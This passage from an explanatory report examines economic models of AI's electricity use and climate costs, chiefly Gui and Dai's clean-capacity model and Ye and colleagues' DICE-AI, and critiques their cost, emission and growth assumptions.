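- the saving in generation costs and the avoided climate damage, for output that replaces fossil power;
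- plus the net benefit of any AI the project brings about, including profit, gains to other people and help with adaptation;
- minus the climate damage from any extra fossil power that this AI uses;
- minus the cost of providing the capacity.

The next table applies this rule to four projects of 10 TWh each, using the numbers from the worked example. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year, before subtracting the cost of capacity.

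| Clean energy before and after (TWh) | Change in AI demand (TWh) | Change in fossil use (TWh) | Profit and wider gains | Adaptation to existing emissions | Damage from AI's own emissions | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource-led, 5 to 15 | 0 | −10 | 750 | 0 | 376 avoided | 1,126 |
| Resource-led, 30 to 40 | +10 | 0 | 267 | 1,271 | 0 | 1,538 |
| Market-led, 40 to 50 | +60 | +50 | 714 | 5,513 | 1,700 added | 4,527 |
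| Market-led, 50 to 60 | 0 | −10 | 750 | 0 | 340 avoided | 1,090 |

The project that raises clean energy from 40 to 50 TWh shows how double-counting happens. Its first TWh or so triggers the jump to frontier AI, which creates 59 TWh of fossil demand. The other 9 TWh then replace some of that fossil power. An observer who arrived after the jump might credit the project with both avoiding 3.6 million tonnes of emissions and making frontier AI possible. But emissions are 20 million tonnes higher than they would be without the project.

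This project has the highest value in the table, but only because AI helps with adaptation. Without that help, the project would lose $1.3 billion a year before counting the cost of capacity. It breaks even if frontier AI prevents about 3.3% of climate damage. The two projects that replace fossil power are worth slightly more without adaptation, because each tonne of emissions they avoid would have caused its full damage.

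The project's value also depends on when similar AI would have been built without it. The $100 damage per tonne is a present value that covers centuries of warming, and in the model, the AI available in one period reduces the damage across that whole span. If another developer would have built equally capable AI two years later, the project should get credit for only two years of the benefits. The extra fossil emissions would continue to cause damage long after those two years.

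Using prices in place of costs can mislead an analyst. If a utility sells the clean power for $70 per MWh but spends $50 generating it, the developer saves only $30 and the utility earns the other $20. Replacing fossil power at the frontier is then worth $99 rather than $109, including the wider gains from the developer's profit. A subsidy to the utility moves money from taxpayers to the utility's owners and does not change this value, unless it changes how much capacity the utility builds.

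The analysis must also avoid counting construction costs twice. If c_r comes from a long-term contract price, it normally already covers construction, so V(y) should include only costs that the price leaves out, such as new transmission lines paid for by other customers. Gui and Dai's case study seems to count construction twice, because it takes c_r from contract prices and also includes the cost of building solar farms in V(y). Correcting this would make clean capacity look more worthwhile than their results suggest.

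Finally, clean capacity is worth less if its output is unreliable. Gui and Dai consider a supply that delivers either its full output or nothing. If it delivers 80% of the time and has no storage, replacing fossil power at the frontier is worth 80% of $109, or $87 for each MWh of potential output. New AI made possible by the clean power also uses some fossil power whenever the supply fails. In the resource-led example, AI's electricity use would grow to 44 TWh, with about 9 TWh coming from fossil plants. That is less than the 16 TWh of fossil power it would have used without clean power, but more than the zero in the simpler version of the model. Storage can remove the remaining fossil use, and its cost should then be included in V(y).

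## When does clean investment leave AI running on fossil power?

The worked example so far held clean capacity fixed, so only the developer made a choice. In Gui and Dai's Propositions 3 and 4, the policymaker also chooses the clean capacity that maximises welfare. The best choice depends on d₀, the stock of emissions without AI, because AI can prevent more climate damage when that stock is larger. This choice can leave AI running partly on fossil power under market-led scaling, but tends to push fossil power out under resource-led scaling.

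### How a worse climate changes the best policy

Suppose the cost of providing clean capacity rises by $2 per megawatt-hour (MWh) with each extra terawatt-hour (TWh), so that the 50th TWh costs $100 per MWh on top of the cost of generation. The other numbers are the same as in the worked example. The table shows, for four values of d₀, the best amount of clean energy and the amount of fossil energy the developer then buys.

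| d₀ (million tonnes) | Market-led: clean (TWh) | Market-led: fossil (TWh) | Resource-led: clean (TWh) | Resource-led: fossil (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 250 | 39 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 45 | 54 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 55 | 45 | 64 | 0 |

Under market-led scaling with no existing emissions, clean capacity costs more than it is worth, so the policymaker provides none and the developer builds nothing. With existing emissions of 250 million tonnes, AI prevents enough damage to justify 39 TWh of clean energy, just enough for the developer to start on clean power alone. Above about 340 million tonnes, it is worth helping the developer reach the frontier, which takes 100 TWh. The policymaker adds clean energy until another MWh costs $109, the value of replacing a MWh of fossil power. That happens at about 55 TWh, so fossil plants supply the other 45 TWh.

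After that, a worse climate makes no difference. AI is already as capable as it can be, so more clean energy would only replace fossil power, and the value of replacing it does not depend on d₀. Gui and Dai call this outcome the adaptation trap.

Under resource-led scaling, the developer expands only as far as cheap clean power allows. A policymaker who wants more capable AI has to provide more clean energy, so capability and clean supply rise together in what is called the adaptation pathway. At 1,000 million tonnes, the best policy provides almost the same amount of clean energy under both kinds of scaling, but only market-led AI also burns fossil fuel.

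Proposition 3 gives two conditions for market-led scaling. If either holds, AI runs without fossil power whatever the value of d₀:

(a) θ ≤ the larger of [(1 + α)/λ]·c_f·k and c_r·k

(b) V′(k) ≤ η(c_f − c_r) + (1 − b)·e_f·ξ

Condition (a) means that frontier AI is not valuable enough for the developer to finish scaling up to it on fossil power. In the example, this holds only if frontier AI is worth $6.7 billion or less, but it is worth $8 billion. Condition (b) means that even the last unit of clean capacity is worth its cost, but here that unit costs $200 per MWh and is worth $109. Because both conditions fail, AI uses fossil power at and above a threshold d̄_m.

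Under resource-led scaling (Proposition 4), AI uses some fossil power at every value of d₀ if the developer would reach the frontier on fossil power alone (θ ≥ [(1 + α)/λ]·c_f·k) and condition (b) fails. Otherwise, AI runs entirely on clean power once d₀ reaches a threshold, d̄_c, which is zero in the example. If the cost of clean capacity rose five times as fast, AI would use 11 TWh of clean energy and 5 TWh of fossil energy until d₀ reached about 800 million tonnes. At that point, the value of adaptation would justify moving to almost 20 TWh, all of it clean.

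"Trap" is a harsh name for an outcome that maximises welfare in the model, where blocking frontier AI to avoid its emissions would make people worse off. The name would fit better if AI's emissions worsened the climate enough to strengthen the case for more fossil-powered AI later. The model can't include this feedback because it has only one period. The feedback would probably be weak, since AI in Gui and Dai's American case emits about 119 million tonnes a year, or 0.3% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

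### The four calibrated cases

Gui and Dai set the model's parameters using data from the United States, China and the European Union. A fourth case combines European costs with an American-sized market. They have since revised the case study heavily, and press accounts such as AI World's *Why AI's clean energy story needs a price not just a pledge* (2026) describe an earlier version. In that version, the cost of clean capacity had to fall by at least 94.5% before American AI would run entirely on clean power. With the current parameters, the required fall is 82%.

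| | A: American | B: Chinese | C: European | D: European costs, American market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scaling | Market-led | Market-led | Resource-led | Resource-led |
| Value of frontier AI (θ) | $109 billion | $34 billion | $19 billion | $109 billion |
| Electricity for frontier AI (k) | 326 TWh | 275 TWh | 311 TWh | 311 TWh |
| Clean power, per MWh (c_r) | $50 | $48 | $65 | $65 |
| Grid power, per MWh (c_f) | $88 | $151 | $146 | $146 |
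| Damage per tonne (ξ) | $40 | $13.50 | $95 | $95 |
| Resulting AI capability | 1 | 1 | 0.585 | 1 |
| Resulting clean share | 0.6% | About 72% | 100% | 12.5% |

"Fossil" power in these cases means ordinary grid power, with each grid's average emission rate. A clean share of 0.6% means that almost none of AI's electricity comes from clean capacity dedicated to it. It does not mean that fossil plants supply the other 99.4%, because gas and coal supply only about three-fifths of American electricity.

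In the American case, frontier AI is worth $109 billion a year and would need only $29 billion of grid power. The developer therefore scales to the frontier with or without clean capacity, and a worse climate does not change that decision. The same is true of the case with European costs and an American market, even though its scaling is resource-led. Clean investment causes no extra fossil use in either case. AI World's explanation, that renewable expansion relaxes a limit on scaling, fits only the Chinese case.

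In this case, frontier AI on grid power alone would cost $42 billion and earn $34 billion. The developer needs about 198 TWh of clean energy, or 72% of the total, before frontier AI becomes worthwhile. Replacing grid power would by itself justify only 125 TWh. The policymaker provides the rest to get frontier AI and its help with adaptation. This extra investment becomes worthwhile once d₀ reaches 8.8 billion tonnes, which the world emits in less than three months. Gui and Dai note that at realistic values of d₀ all the cases are far beyond their thresholds, so a worse climate would no longer change the results.

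The Chinese case is sensitive to small changes. If frontier AI were worth about 5% more, the developer would need less help to reach it, and the clean share would fall to 45.4%. Larger benefits to the rest of the economy would raise the clean share. In the model, each dollar of AI profit comes with another 88 cents of these benefits. Raising that amount by 70% would make it worthwhile to power frontier AI entirely with clean energy, as would raising the damage per tonne from $13.50 to about $130.

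The result also relies on a charge for uncertain prices. Chinese grid power costs $119 per MWh on average in Gui and Dai's data, and they add $32 because the price varies and developers dislike risk. Without the extra $32, frontier AI would pay for itself on grid power, and the best clean share would drop from 72% to about 16%.

AI in the European case is entirely clean, but its capability stops growing at 0.585, where it uses 83 TWh. Providing the last MWh costs over $200 of capacity and gains the developer nothing, so it can be justified only if AI reduces climate damage through adaptation. Without that benefit, the best policy would support only 5 to 6 TWh. The pathway therefore depends heavily on the 15% adaptation figure, for which the evidence is weak. If efficiency gains cut frontier AI's electricity needs by about 23%, European AI could reach the frontier and stay clean.

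### Working through the American case

The American result takes only a few lines to reproduce, because AI is at the frontier whatever the policymaker does. One more MWh of clean energy replaces one MWh of grid power, and its value is

1.88 × ($88 − $50) + $40 × (1 − 0.15) × 0.367 = $71 + $12, or about $84.

The avoided climate damage, $12, is only about a seventh of the total. On the other side, Gui and Dai put the annual cost of clean capacity at 0.049 × y^1.34 billion dollars, with y in TWh. The cost of one more MWh is therefore

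V′(y) = $66 × y^0.34.

This equals $84 when y is about 2 TWh, or 0.6% of the 326 TWh that frontier AI needs. The cost of capacity rises to $470 per MWh by the last unit.

Gui and Dai got $40 a tonne by averaging California's permit price and the starting price in a proposed federal law. They call it a conservative measure of climate damage because permit prices are usually well below the social cost of carbon. Using EPA's social cost of carbon, $190 a tonne, would raise the value of clean energy to $131 per MWh, but the best amount of clean energy would still be only 7.6 TWh, a clean share of 2.3%. Justifying the last unit of clean energy would take a carbon value of nearly $1,300 a tonne.

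The electricity figure matters much less. Gui and Dai acknowledge that their data cover all data-centre computing, not just AI. If AI accounts for a third of the total, the policymaker still provides 2 TWh, and the clean share rises to 1.9%. The share stays so low because the cost of capacity rises steeply.

### Is clean capacity really that expensive?

That steep rise comes from four Chinese solar projects. The first three total 8.5 gigawatts and cost an average of $0.60 billion per gigawatt. Adding the fourth, an 8-gigawatt solar farm at Ordos in Inner Mongolia, raises total capacity by 94% and the average cost per gigawatt by 25%. Gui and Dai chose the exponent of 1.34 to match this increase, then used it to describe how costs would rise with capacity in the United States.

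The Ordos project is a poor guide to the price of solar panels. Its $11 billion budget also covers 4 gigawatts of wind, 4 gigawatts of coal and a large battery, according to Reuters' *China Three Gorges Renewables Plans $11 Bln New Energy Project* (2024). Yicai Global's *China Three Gorges Renewables to Build USD11 Billion New Energy Power Supply* also lists a small solar thermal plant. Gui and Dai divided the money between solar panels and wind turbines only, which puts the solar farm's share at $7.3 billion. Dividing it by capacity among solar, wind and coal reduces that share to $5.5 billion and the exponent to about 1.1. The lower exponent still doesn't separate the effect of building more from differences between sites.

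American data also make $470 look implausible. *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) found that power from new solar farms cost an average of $60 per MWh in 2024, including construction and before tax credits. Companies had built 111 gigawatts of solar farms by then. Powering frontier AI in the American case would take about 186 gigawatts, or roughly six years of building at the 2024 rate. Suitable land is also plentiful. *Solar Photovoltaics and Land-Based Wind Technical Potential and Supply Curves* (Lopez, Pinchuk and colleagues, 2024) estimates that solar farms in the mainland United States could generate 109,000 TWh a year under its strictest limits on where developers can build, more than 300 times what frontier AI needs.

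Double counting construction costs also makes clean capacity look too expensive. The cost of building a solar farm appears in both the $50 contract price and V, while the cost of building fossil plants appears only in the grid price. Gui and Dai check V by noting that the first TWh costs $49 per MWh, close to the full cost of American solar power, but the developer then pays another $50 for the same power. They defend their figures on the grounds that using market prices for both clean and grid power largely cancels out any common retail margin, but this doesn't cancel the extra construction cost on the solar side.

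An analyst could remove the duplication in two ways. The first keeps construction costs in V and charges the developer only for running the plant, about $10.50 per MWh on Lopez and colleagues' figures. The second keeps the $50 contract price and leaves only the cost of new transmission lines in V. The table shows how each correction changes the American case.

| Assumptions | Cost of the last MWh of capacity | Clean share |
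|---|---|---|
| Gui and Dai's | $470 | 0.6% |
| Carbon at $190 a tonne | $470 | 2.3% |
| Exponent of 1.1 | $135 | 0.9% |
| Exponent of 1.1, carbon at $190 | $135 | 74% |
| Construction only in V | $470 | 4% |
| Construction only in the contract price | $97 | 64% |
| Construction only in V, exponent of 1.1 | $135 | 100% |
| Construction only in the contract price, exponent of 1.1 | $28 | 100% |

Lowering the exponent has little effect on its own, because even the first gigawatt costs $80 per MWh and a MWh of clean energy is worth only $84. It changes the result substantially when combined with either a higher carbon value or a correction for double counting. The steep curve also makes the two corrections for double counting differ, because the whole cost of a solar farm rises with capacity when construction is counted in V, but only the transmission cost rises when construction is counted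 in the contract price.

Other adjustments support Gui and Dai's conclusion. They spread construction costs over 20 years without interest, and note that including interest would make full clean supply harder to justify. Lopez and colleagues charge 6.8% of the construction cost each year, whereas Gui and Dai's method implies 5%. Using the higher rate would cut the 64% in the table to about 26%, although the figure would be 97% with carbon at $190 a tonne.

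Solar power also becomes less useful as more of it is generated at the same hours. Seel and colleagues found that a MWh of solar power was worth $32 on American wholesale markets in 2024, but only $18 in California, where solar has a 30% share. Solar projects with batteries cost $87 per MWh before tax credits, about the same as grid power in the American case, and their batteries can typically supply power for only a few hours. If all clean power cost that much, most of the gain from using it would come from lower emissions. This evidence is a better argument for rising costs than the Ordos project, but it doesn't support a figure close to $470.

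A steep curve is most believable over a short period. Developers could not build 186 gigawatts of solar in one year at close to the normal price, and Seel and colleagues expect only about 9% of the solar capacity now seeking a grid connection to open if past patterns continue. Gui and Dai say their curve describes the next stage of building, not the whole history of solar, and that their single period represents one phase of AI development, since governments often revise their policies. But the build-out would take years, so a curve for the next stage should not be used to determine its cost.

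Over longer periods, building more solar has made it cheaper. Scientific American's *AI's Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution* reports that solar prices fall about 20% each time world capacity doubles. In the model, each doubling raises the cost of another unit by 27%. The 20% figure tracks costs over time, while the 27% figure compares projects available at one moment. The savings also depend on construction worldwide, and American AI would account for only part of that. Still, the model omits the benefit of making later projects cheaper. Dardour and Zamora (2026), writing for the International Renewable Energy Agency, put the world average cost of new solar power at $44 per MWh in 2025. More than 90% of that year's new large renewable projects were cheaper than the cheapest new fossil plant.

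On these figures, the American case gives no reliable estimate of how much clean capacity AI should have.

### Which kind of scaling applies?

Scaling is market-led if λ is at least 1 + α, or about 2.47. To estimate λ, Gui and Dai compared private AI investment with each region's best score on the MMMU benchmark in 2023, 2024 and 2025. American investment rose from $67 billion to $109 billion and then $286 billion, while the best American score rose from 59.4 to 78.2 and then 85.4. The fitted λ is 3.46 for the United States, 3.19 for China and 1.98 for the European Union.

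Three data points are far too few to place a region on one side of that line. Gui and Dai report a 95% confidence interval of −19 to 26 for the American estimate, and add that no region's data can rule out either kind of scaling. The dividing line is also uncertain, because it comes from one year of electricity data for the same three regions.

Investment is an imperfect measure of what customers would pay for better AI. It rose partly because AI spread to more users, which makes λ look too high. Estimates based on AI prices keep the United States market-led but switch China to resource-led and Europe to market-led. Prices are also imperfect, because companies give away some of their best models to win customers. Scores near the top of the test understate recent progress, which inflates both λ and the dividing line.

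Gui and Dai conclude that only the American classification holds across methods. They treat the estimates as starting points for scenarios and argue that the case study remains valid, because the four cases cover both kinds of scaling and a reclassified region would resemble a different case. Reclassifying a region would therefore not undermine the theory, but a Chinese or European policymaker would still not know whether to expect the trap or the pathway.

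The uncertainty in λ hardly matters for the United States. Frontier AI is worth so much more than its electricity that the developer would reach the frontier on grid power with any λ above about 0.65. The $109 billion used as the value of frontier AI matters more, and is actually the amount private investors put into AI in 2024. If less than about $29 billion of that were left after paying for chips, buildings and staff, frontier AI would no longer pay for itself on grid power alone, and clean capacity could start to affect how far the developer goes.

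### AI that makes clean capacity cheaper

AI could make renewables cheaper by improving wind and sunshine forecasts, grid management or battery use. Gui and Dai represent this by multiplying V by a factor that falls as AI becomes more capable. This makes it easier to justify powering frontier AI entirely with clean energy, but smaller savings can make the trap more likely.

In the Chinese case, a 10% saving at the frontier lowers the trap's threshold from 8.8 to 5.5 billion tonnes, because frontier AI helps to pay for its own clean capacity. That saving does not make AI cleaner, because to get the developer to the frontier, the policymaker was already providing more clean energy than replacing grid power would justify. Extra capacity becomes worthwhile only when the saving exceeds 14.4%. A 20% saving would raise the clean share to about 88%, and a 24% saving would replace grid power entirely.

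### Clean power that is sometimes unavailable

Unreliable clean supply can require a lot of fossil backup. Cheap clean power encourages the developer to build a larger system, so resource-led AI can end up using more fossil power than it would have without clean capacity. In the European case, this happens when clean supply is available less than about 98% of the time.

The threshold is so high because European AI without dedicated clean power uses only 1.4 TWh of grid power in the model. An 83-TWh system that falls back on the grid 2% of the time uses slightly more than that. European data centres actually used 63.5 TWh in 2024, according to the IEA figures that Gui and Dai cite, which suggests that the model greatly exaggerates how much developers there depend on cheap clean power. The case study also treats its clean contracts as fully clean, although their prices are for power that matches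 only 80% of a buyer's demand hour by hour.

Batteries or flexible computing can turn unreliable output into steady supply, at a cost. If each unit of capacity delivers a dependable share ζ of its potential output, the last unit of dependable supply costs V′(k/ζ)/ζ. With ζ at 80% and a cost exponent of 1.34, that is 35% more than in the basic model. Making supply more dependable always helps the adaptation pathway. Under market-led scaling, a large enough improvement can make AI fully clean, but a smaller one makes the trap occur sooner.

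### A utility that responds to subsidies

Governments usually pay other organisations to build clean capacity. In another extension, the policymaker sets a subsidy s, a utility decides how much to build, and the developer then chooses its capability. The utility sells clean power at a fixed price p_r and expands until

V′(y) = p_r − c_r + s.

If the utility earned no margin on its sales, even the 2 TWh in the American case would need a subsidy of about $84 per MWh, and full coverage would need $470. Under market-led scaling, a larger subsidy budget makes frontier AI cleaner but also makes the trap occur earlier, because the policymaker can afford to help the developer reach the frontier sooner. With a very small budget, the utility may never build enough for the developer to reach the frontier, and AI then stays small and clean. Under resource-led scaling, a larger budget only makes the pathway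 easier to reach.

### Competition between developers

Gui and Dai also consider two competing developers that first choose how capable to make their AI systems and then set prices. Customers differ in how much they value better AI, so the developer with the more capable system can charge more. If both systems were equally capable, competition would drive their prices to zero, so each developer gains by differing from its rival.

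When two developers share the market, each earns less from greater capability and is more sensitive to the cost of power. If frontier AI is moderately valuable, at least one of them runs entirely on clean energy, even under market-led scaling. If it is less valuable, as in the Chinese case, only one developer survives. If it is very valuable, both end up in the trap. With American parameters and a d₀ of 10 billion tonnes, this happens when frontier AI is worth more than $170.5 billion, well below the $286 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025.

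These results come from numerical experiments, because the equations for two developers have no general solution. Gui and Dai infer that competition policy could make AI cleaner by weakening the incentive to expand. However, each developer in the model chooses its capability only once, so neither can profit from getting to market first. If the first company to reach a new capability wins most of the customers, competition could make developers more willing to use whatever power they can get soonest.

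## Do AI's economic gains outweigh its climate costs?

AI's economic gains probably outweigh its climate costs. Economists who have compared the two find that the gains are larger under most assumptions, and much larger if governments tax carbon heavily enough. But the result depends less on data centres' electricity use than on how much AI expands the rest of the economy, which also burns fossil fuels, and on whether warming slows economic growth. The gains and losses also often fall on different people.

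### Damage as a share of GDP

In the simplest comparison, Muller set his estimate of the damage from AI's electricity use in the United States, $3.7 billion a year, against possible increases in the country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so a 0.5% increase is worth $155 billion, and the damage is 2.4% of that. If AI adds 0.1%, the damage is about 12% of the gain. The damage would equal the gain if AI added 0.012%.

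Without cryptocurrency mines, Muller's total for all data centres is $19.5 billion. If AI accounts for one third of that, rather than the 15% he assumed, its damage is $6.5 billion, still only 4% of the gain from a 0.5% boost and 21% of the gain from a 0.1% boost.

GDP is a rough measure of benefit, and Muller calls his calculation provisional. GDP includes the money companies spend on replacing worn-out chips, which leaves nobody better off, and it misses much of the value people get from free AI services. Even if total benefits exceed total damages, that doesn't justify every data centre, since some computing jobs are worth less than the damage they cause.

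The comparison also leaves out emissions from the extra GDP. The United States emits roughly 4.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from energy, or about 0.15 kilograms per dollar of GDP. At $190 a tonne, that is 3 cents of damage per dollar. If the extra output is as carbon-intensive as the rest, a 0.5% increase in GDP adds 24 million tonnes and $4.6 billion of damage, which is more than Muller's estimate for AI's own electricity. Worldwide, the damage is closer to 7 cents per dollar of GDP.

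Most of the climate damage falls outside the United States, but the GDP in Muller's comparison is American. Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. AI easily passes that test on these figures, but the winners aren't compensating the losers. The benefits and damage are also split unevenly between states. California earns 37% of the data-processing industry's GDP, but its data centres cause 2% of the national damage. In North Dakota, the damage from data centres is more than five times the industry's contribution to the state's GDP.

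### How DICE-AI works

Ye and colleagues built DICE-AI, a version of the DICE model, to cover future growth and the whole world. Every five years, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary investment, AI investment and cutting emissions. The planner chooses the split that gives people the highest welfare over time, with less weight on later years. In the model, AI affects the economy and the climate in four ways.

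It raises productivity, meaning how much the world produces from a given amount of labour and capital:

Productivity growth = baseline growth + θ × (extra AI output) × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of productivity, θ sets the strength of AI's effect, and β is positive, so AI adds less to growth as productivity rises. This reflects evidence that new ideas become harder to find. AI also automates work, which raises the share of income going to owners of machines, buildings and other capital. That share starts at 30% and can rise to 34% or 40%, depending on the growth case.

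Emissions come from capital:

Emissions = (1 − Ω) × (σ × K + σ_AI × K_AI)

K_AI is AI capital, K is all other capital, and the two σ terms are their emissions per dollar. In 2020, AI capital emits 0.23 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar, compared with roughly 0.13 for other capital. Ω is the share of the world's emissions that AI helps avoid at no extra cost, for example by making power grids more efficient. It rises with AI output to a maximum of 10%. AI capital also helps with adaptation, which reduces the damage from warming.

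In the emissions equation, AI raises emissions through economic growth as well as computing. If AI lets a factory make more with the same machines, emissions do not change at first. But people invest some of the extra income in more factories, vehicles and buildings, which add to emissions. Automation adds to the effect by making machines a better investment than workers.

### Two cases for growth

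Ye and colleagues ran the model for two kinds of future. In the modest-growth case, AI resembles earlier information technology. Output per person grows by 2.1% a year, against 1.8% in standard DICE, and is about 14% higher by 2100. In the rapid-growth case, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100. They compare these futures with one in which AI investment stays at 0.3% of output, its 2020 share.

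The weak policy in the table is a world carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year. The optimal tax is the carbon price that maximises welfare in the model.

| | Standard DICE | Modest growth | Rapid growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100, weak policy (billion tonnes) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100, weak policy | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Warming by 2100, optimal tax | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 3.3°C |
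| Social cost of carbon in 2050, weak policy | $166 | $126 | $396 |
| Social cost of carbon in 2100, weak policy | $492 | $376 | $4,239 |
| Optimal carbon tax in 2050 | $132 | $105 | $105 |
| Optimal carbon tax in 2100 | $356 | $291 | $557 |

Under weak policy, AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the modest case and 0.8°C in the rapid one. In the modest case, the larger economy adds 12.8 billion tonnes to annual emissions in 2100, computing adds 9.9 billion, and AI's applications cut them by about 8 billion. In the rapid case, the larger economy adds 21.2 billion, computing adds 40.4 billion, and AI's applications cut them by only about 12 billion.

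AI changes the social cost of carbon in opposite directions. Modest growth lowers it, because AI's help with adaptation outweighs the slightly higher temperature. Without that help, the 2050 figure would be $171 instead of $126, or a little above standard DICE. Rapid growth raises it enormously, because each tonne warms an already hot world with far more output to lose. (The $425 and $4,107 that Ye and colleagues quote in their main text for 2050 and 2100 are the figures without adaptation.)

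The optimal tax rises much less because it prevents much of the warming that makes each tonne so damaging. In the rapid case it starts lower than in standard DICE, at $36 in 2025 instead of $69, because people later in the century are so much richer that the planner gives less weight to a dollar of damage to them. The optimal policy cuts emissions to zero by 2100 but still allows 3.3°C of warming, nearly as much as standard DICE has under weak policy. Anyone who thinks that no amount of consumption can make up for that much warming would have reason to reject this policy, even though it is optimal in the model.

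### What climate damage takes from the gains

Ye and colleagues express welfare as a permanent percentage change in everyone's consumption. Before subtracting climate costs, AI's benefit is equivalent to a permanent increase of 7.6% in the modest case and 87% in the rapid case. The next table shows how much climate costs reduce these gains.

| Climate policy | Modest growth: loss of consumption | Modest growth: share of gain | Rapid growth: loss of consumption | Rapid growth: share of gain |
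|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 1.6% | 21% | 23.2% | 27% |
| Optimal tax | 0.3% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 2°C limit | 0.8% | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

People are better off with AI in every row. The 2°C limit costs more than the optimal tax because it requires more spending on emission cuts than the planner would choose.

The losses under weak policy probably overstate the damage AI causes. Ye and colleagues compared each outcome with an ideal world that has AI's benefits but follows a temperature path from standard DICE. They appear to have used the path with an optimal tax, which reaches 2.6°C in 2100. The maximum gain is the same for every policy, and AI still causes a loss when warming is 2.8°C, which would make little sense if the ideal world had warmed by 3.4°C. If they did use the optimal-tax path, the 21% figure comes from comparing a world at 3.5°C with one at 2.6°C. AI accounts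 for only 0.1°C of that difference in 2100, and weak policy accounts for the rest. AI's contribution grows later, since peak warming under weak policy is 6.4°C with modest AI growth and 5.4°C in standard DICE. In the rapid case, AI accounts for about half of the difference in 2100.

The economists also tested a discount rate like that in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics, which gives much more weight to future generations. At that rate, climate costs under weak policy equal 32% of the gain in the modest case and 45% in the rapid one. A milder damage function, in which 3°C of warming reduces output by 2.1% instead of 3.1%, lowers the share to 5% in the modest case but leaves it at 25% in the rapid one.

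The result changes most if warming lowers the rate of economic growth. In DICE, a hot year reduces that year's output. Under the alternative assumption, 3°C of warming cuts annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points, so the losses accumulate over decades. Climate costs then equal 106% of AI's gain in the modest case under weak policy, the only tested combination that leaves people worse off. With an optimal tax, the figure is 8%. Economists have not settled whether warming has this lasting effect, and the answer affects the result more than any uncertainty about data centres.

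### Climate policy and AI investment

Ye and colleagues find that a stricter climate policy raises the best level of AI investment, even if AI adds to emissions. In the modest case, the best level in 2100 is 3.3% of world output under weak policy and 3.7% with a 2°C limit. In the rapid case, it rises from 5.1% to 12.7%. AI is a better investment in a cooler world because warming destroys part of the output that AI helps produce.

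This finding describes what a planner would choose for the whole world. A single company does not take into account the damage its emissions do to the future return on AI, though it does notice a carbon tax on its electricity bill. DICE-AI also has no separate electricity sector. Its planner cuts emissions by the same percentage across the whole economy, so the model cannot show whether reserving clean power for AI is better than providing it for everyone.

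### Where the computing emissions come from

In the rapid case, computing emits 40.4 billion tonnes a year, slightly more than the world now emits from all fossil fuels. If all of that came from electricity at 0.42 tonnes per megawatt-hour, about today's world average for data centres, AI would use around 96,000 TWh a year, more than three times current world electricity consumption. The implied electricity use is somewhat lower because the model's total also includes emissions from making equipment.

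Part of the reason is that Ye and colleagues start from AI-sector emissions of 220 million tonnes in 2020, within a range of published estimates from 38 million to 330 million. Those estimates cover all data centres, and AI used only about 15% of data-centre electricity even in 2024. The Italian energy magazine RiEnergia cites an IEA estimate of about 180 million tonnes for data centres' electricity in the mid-2020s.

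The mismatch matters because the economists divide the 220 million tonnes of emissions by $0.95 trillion of AI capital to get 0.23 kilograms per dollar. They calculate that capital by nearly doubling the recorded investment in AI companies, to allow for spending missing from the data. If AI caused 15% of the emissions, the result would be about 0.035 kilograms per dollar, roughly a quarter of the figure for other capital. AI capital is also hard to measure, so the true figure is uncertain, but the evidence that AI capital is dirtier than other capital is weak.

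The rest comes from how slowly AI's emissions per dollar fall. In 2020 they fall 3.4 times as fast as those of the rest of the economy. This advantage shrinks until 2050, after which both fall at the same rate. Ye and colleagues justify the faster initial decline by noting that electricity is becoming cleaner faster than the economy as a whole, and that data centres' energy use per computation has fallen by about 20% a year since 2010. They do not explain why the advantage should disappear by 2050. A partial defence is that cheaper, more efficient chips let a company buy more computing for the same money, so emissions per dollar fall more slowly than emissions per computation. In the rapid case, this rate of decline affects warming more than any other assumption specific to AI.

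En-ROADS, a climate simulator developed by the MIT Sloan School of Management and the organisation Climate Interactive, gives a much smaller figure. According to Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS*, generating data centres' electricity emits 0.4 billion tonnes in 2026 and 1.25 billion in 2100, when they use nearly 6,500 TWh. Emissions grow slowly because energy use per computation keeps falling and the grid becomes somewhat cleaner. A low starting point does not explain the difference, since the simulator has data centres using 810 TWh in 2026, well above the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025.

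If DICE-AI's modest case used 1.25 billion tonnes instead of 9.9 billion, AI's net addition to emissions in 2100 would fall from about 14 billion tonnes to 6 or 7 billion. AI would still raise emissions, but almost entirely by making the economy larger.

### Growth by historical analogy

Ye and colleagues had little direct evidence for the rapid case, so they looked at three earlier industrial revolutions. They found that growth rose by a factor of 2.5 in the age of steam, 2.24 in the late nineteenth century and 2.08 after 1970. They chose parameters that raise growth in 2100 by a similar factor, from DICE's 1.8% to 4.1%.

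Comparing growth rates as ratios makes the earlier changes look larger than they were. In England, steam raised productivity growth from 2% to 5% a decade, or by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The later revolutions added about 0.7 and 1.3 points to yearly growth in world output per person. The rapid case adds 2.3 points, more than any of them. The analogy therefore gives the rapid case only loose support, though it remains possible because AI might speed up research in a way that steam engines could not.

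The modest case, by contrast, is cautious about AI's gains. It starts from economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by 0.53% over a decade, which Ye and colleagues halve because they count automation separately. Other studies they review estimate gains of more than 1% a year. The actual outcome could easily fall between the two cases, and Ye and colleagues don't assign a probability to either.

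Both cases also describe an average person. As automation shifts income from wages to capital, people who own shares gain more than people who live on wages. The model leaves out this effect. It also leaves out differences between countries, such as between a hot, poor country that loses crops and a cool, rich one that hosts the AI companies.

### Emissions that AI could help avoid

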